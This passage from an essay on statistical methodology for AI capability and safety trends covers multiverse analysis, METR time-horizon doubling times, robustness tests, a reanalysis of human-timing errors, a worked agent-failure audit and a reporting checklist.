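The share of analyses that support a claim depends on how many versions of each option the analyst includes, so it is not the probability that the claim is true. Suppose an analyst starts with Gulyas's six doubling times, whose median is about 125 days, and adds six versions of the human-relative horizon from *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*. Calculating that horizon involves dividing by a number close to zero, and each version gives a doubling time of about 58 days. The median of all 12 falls to 85 days, which none of the analyses produced.

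Poor choices can also hide a real effect. In *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, Bryan et al. (2019) warn that researchers who repeat a study have enough freedom in their analysis to make a sound finding appear to fail. A critic could similarly hide a real trend in AI progress by adding dozens of weak analyses to a multiverse.

Steegen et al. recommend including every plausible option, but say that variation is uninformative when one option is clearly the best. Often no option is clearly the best. Short et al. (2026) observe in *Multicurious* that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory.

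Analysts can still rule out weak options without looking at the trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the time a task takes humans raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. On such a benchmark, human time predicts difficulty too poorly for a time horizon to mean much.

Another way is to test which option best predicts results left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian found that a logistic curve with one slope for all AI models beat METR's headline method on 11 of 12 measures of prediction quality. Their work also shows that a good option can look bad if it is implemented poorly. METR's flexible curves hadn't beaten the common slope, probably because METR fitted a separate curve to each AI model. Nguyen and Fithian used a shared curve, which did beat the common slope.

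### Five tests of a claimed trend

#### Restate it without a scale

The safest version of a claim uses only rankings, lags and the dates when released models first reached a level. Suppose company A's models gained 12 points in a year and company B's gained 20. If they started from different levels, another scale could show A gaining more. But if A took 20 months to get from GPT-4's level to o3's and B took 9, B made that improvement faster on every scale that ranks the models in the same order.

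Acceleration is harder to restate, because the later period usually covers higher levels than the earlier one. Suppose a company took 20 months to get from level 1 to level 2 and 9 months to get from level 2 to level 3. Those times don't depend on how the levels are scaled, but calling this an acceleration assumes that the second step was more than 45% as large as the first.

#### Leave something out

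An analyst should recalculate the trend leaving out one benchmark, task family or developer at a time. This can show that the trend comes mostly from one of them, as when nostalgebraist separated the industry's record by company and traced the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI.

Leaving out any data will change the estimate a little, so the analyst also needs to know how much change to expect by chance. When Ho and colleagues removed random sets of benchmarks, the estimated pace of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of trials, compared with 0.55 for the full set. If removing a similar number of coding benchmarks pushed the pace outside that range, the trend would depend unusually heavily on coding.

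Ho and colleagues used a similar comparison to judge the 0.12-unit advantage that models had on benchmarks whose results developers publish. They repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups, and on average about 22% of the splits produced a difference at least that large.

#### Predict later models

A curve can fit past models well and still fail on the next one, as the S-curve from Ge and colleagues did. A fairer test is to predict later models from earlier ones, as Epoch AI did with its eight curves. Ho and colleagues projected forward from the trend up to September 2024, a cutoff they chose as a hard case. The projection slightly underestimated results for the following year, when every record-setting model was a reasoning model.

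Forecasts published in advance are better still, because nobody can adjust them with hindsight. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

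That measurement alone was a weaker test of the forecast than it seems. Steady exponential growth from 5 hours in November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of 2026 would have put the record at just under 7 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, and METR's 95% range for the model included 7 hours. Researchers can use a later model to reject a forecast only if they can measure that model precisely enough.

#### Look where the cause should have no effect

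To test a proposed cause for a trend, an analyst can check a measure that the cause should not affect, which medical researchers call a negative control. For example, if reinforcement learning after pretraining explains OpenAI's gains from GPT-4o to o3, the two models should have about the same pretraining loss, and they do.

Negative controls can also correct the size of an effect. Suppose a developer trains a model to avoid medical misinformation, and the share of its medical answers that are false falls from 10% to 4%. Over the same period, false answers about sports fall from 10% to 6%, although the training didn't cover sports. Something else probably improved both, such as greater general knowledge or a more lenient judge. If that other cause had the same proportional effect on both subjects, the effect of the training was

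(4% / 10%) / (6% / 10%) = 0.67

The training therefore cut false medical answers by about a third, not by 60%.

The analyst should choose the control before seeing its result. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML and explained afterwards why newer training methods might not help there. That explanation may be right, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

#### Feed the method constant progress

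Artificial data are useful because the analyst knows the true trend. If a method shows acceleration in data generated with constant progress, the method created the acceleration.

Suppose ability rises by one unit a year. Researchers start with a test that has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 0.5, then switch in year 2 to a test with a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 1.0. The scores follow the ECI's formula. An analyst who assumes both tests have a discrimination of 0.5 divides every change in log-odds by 0.5.

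| Year | True ability | Test | Score | Log-odds | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Old | 38% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Old | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Old | 62% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | New | 27% | −1 | 2 (matched to the old test) |
| 3 | 3 | New | 50% | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | New | 73% | 1 | 6 |

The estimated pace doubles from one unit a year to two when the test changes. Assuming a discrimination of 1.0 for both tests would also give a doubling, from half a unit a year to one. Results from models evaluated on both tests would prevent this error.

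Researchers sometimes have to assume a slope because many benchmarks publish only an overall score. In its study of different domains, METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks, at which doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If a benchmark's tasks were all similar in length and the true slope were twice as steep, the estimated doubling time for time horizons on that benchmark would be half the true one.

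A fuller test uses simulated data that has no acceleration but otherwise resembles the real data, with noise, missing scores and benchmarks that get harder. Ho and colleagues simulated data of this kind, giving each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Their method's false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the amount of noise and the length of the observed period.

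These false alarms limit how much a detection can prove. Suppose an analyst considers a real acceleration as likely as not, and the method never misses one. A detection then raises the probability of a real acceleration from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.38), or 72%. The speed-up that Ho and colleagues found in 2024 was just short of their twofold threshold for a detection. Repeating the simulation with newer benchmarks that are also sharper would help test Lewis's explanation for that speed-up.

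### Do errors in human times change METR's trend?

METR treats its human completion times as exact when it fits its curves. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which was written without access to the raw data, does the same but warns that this assumption could matter a great deal.

On November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that accounts for uncertainty in the human times when estimating the horizons and their doubling time. It covers three problems: METR leaves failed attempts out of the times, many tasks have only a few successful attempts, and some tasks that nobody completed have only a rough estimate. The code is public and nearly all AI-written.

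| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Any variation in the analysis | Doubling time moves by less than 10% |
| Including uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
| Making all the times too long or too short by the typical difference between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Counting failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |

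The intervals widen only a little because random errors on different tasks partly cancel out. Systematic errors don't cancel, but one that is proportionally the same on every task leaves the doubling time unchanged. For comparison, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that correcting a flaw in its curve fitting changed recent horizons by up to 20%.

Failed attempts matter because a person who gives up would probably have needed longer than those who succeeded. Suppose two people finish a task in 1 and 4 hours, so METR records the task's length as 2 hours, the geometric mean of their times. A third person gives up after 5 hours. If that person would have finished in 6 hours, including that time would raise the geometric mean to 2.9 hours, or by 44%.

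These results mean that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their absolute length. If horizons double every 4.3 months, a 2.3-fold error in their length shifts the date when models reach a one-week horizon by about five months. Counting failed attempts shifts it by about 1.5 to 2.5 months.

The reanalysis doesn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, which could change the doubling time. Suppose horizons grew from 15 minutes to 16 hours in two years, doubling six times, or once every 4 months. If the people who timed the 16-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who timed the short ones, the long tasks would take the slower group 32 hours. Measured by the slower group's times, horizons would have doubled seven times, or once every 3.4 months.

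The error Witkin suspects in the long-task times would work in the other direction. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check how skill varied with task difficulty. Until someone checks, the 10% figure covers only the errors the reanalysis could test.

### A safety audit

The same procedure works for safety claims. Suppose a company says that its AI agents became safer because the share of tasks with a failure fell from 2% to 1% in a year. Each failed task counts as one failure. Over the same year, the number of tasks grew fivefold and the number of steps per task grew fourfold.

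| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 times as many |
| Steps per task | 10 | 40 | 4 times as many |
| Total steps | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 20 times as many |
| Failures per task | 2% | 1% | Halved |
| Failures per step | 0.2% | 0.025% | Fell eightfold |
| Total failures | 200 | 500 | Rose 2.5-fold |

The direction of the trend depends on the denominator, so the company can't simply say that its agents became safer. As with harmful chatbot answers, customers need the rate per task, and people who deal with the damage need the total. The rate per step is useful for comparing how reliably agents act, but only if a step means the same thing in both years. If new software records every file an agent opens as a separate step, the rate per step falls even if the agents behave the same way.

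Artificial data can show what the failure rate would have been if the risk per step had not changed. With a 0.2% chance of failure at each step, a 40-step task would fail 1 − 0.998⁴⁰ = 7.7% of the time. The measured rate is 1%, so longer tasks can't explain the improvement.

A change in the type of task might explain the trend. The company can check this by leaving out one type at a time. Suppose 10,000 of the second year's tasks are the same kind of work as before, and 300 of them fail. The other 40,000 are simple new tasks, of which 200 fail. The overall failure rate is 1%, but the rate on the original kind of work has risen from 2% to 3%.

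The company should also check how it finds failures. If its monitoring caught 80% of them in year 1 and 40% in year 2, the measured rate per task would halve even if the true rate stayed the same.

An accurate report would say that failures per task halved, total failures rose 2.5-fold, and the agents became less reliable at the work they were already doing.

### A reporting checklist

A report of a trend in AI capability or safety should give:

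- the claim in one sentence, with the quantity, unit, models, period and curve, and the decision it is meant to inform
- the normalization formula, with the raw numerator and denominator so that others can try a different one
- any change to the tests, the index version, the judge or the human baseline during the period
- the options considered for each choice, when the analyst listed them, and the reason for excluding any
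- the full range of answers, and the choice that moved them most
- the result without the most influential benchmark, task family or developer
- the curve's errors on models released after the fit
- how often the method finds the same trend in artificial data with constant progress
- for safety claims, total failures, failures per task and the share of tasks monitored
- any bias that nobody could test, and the data that would test it
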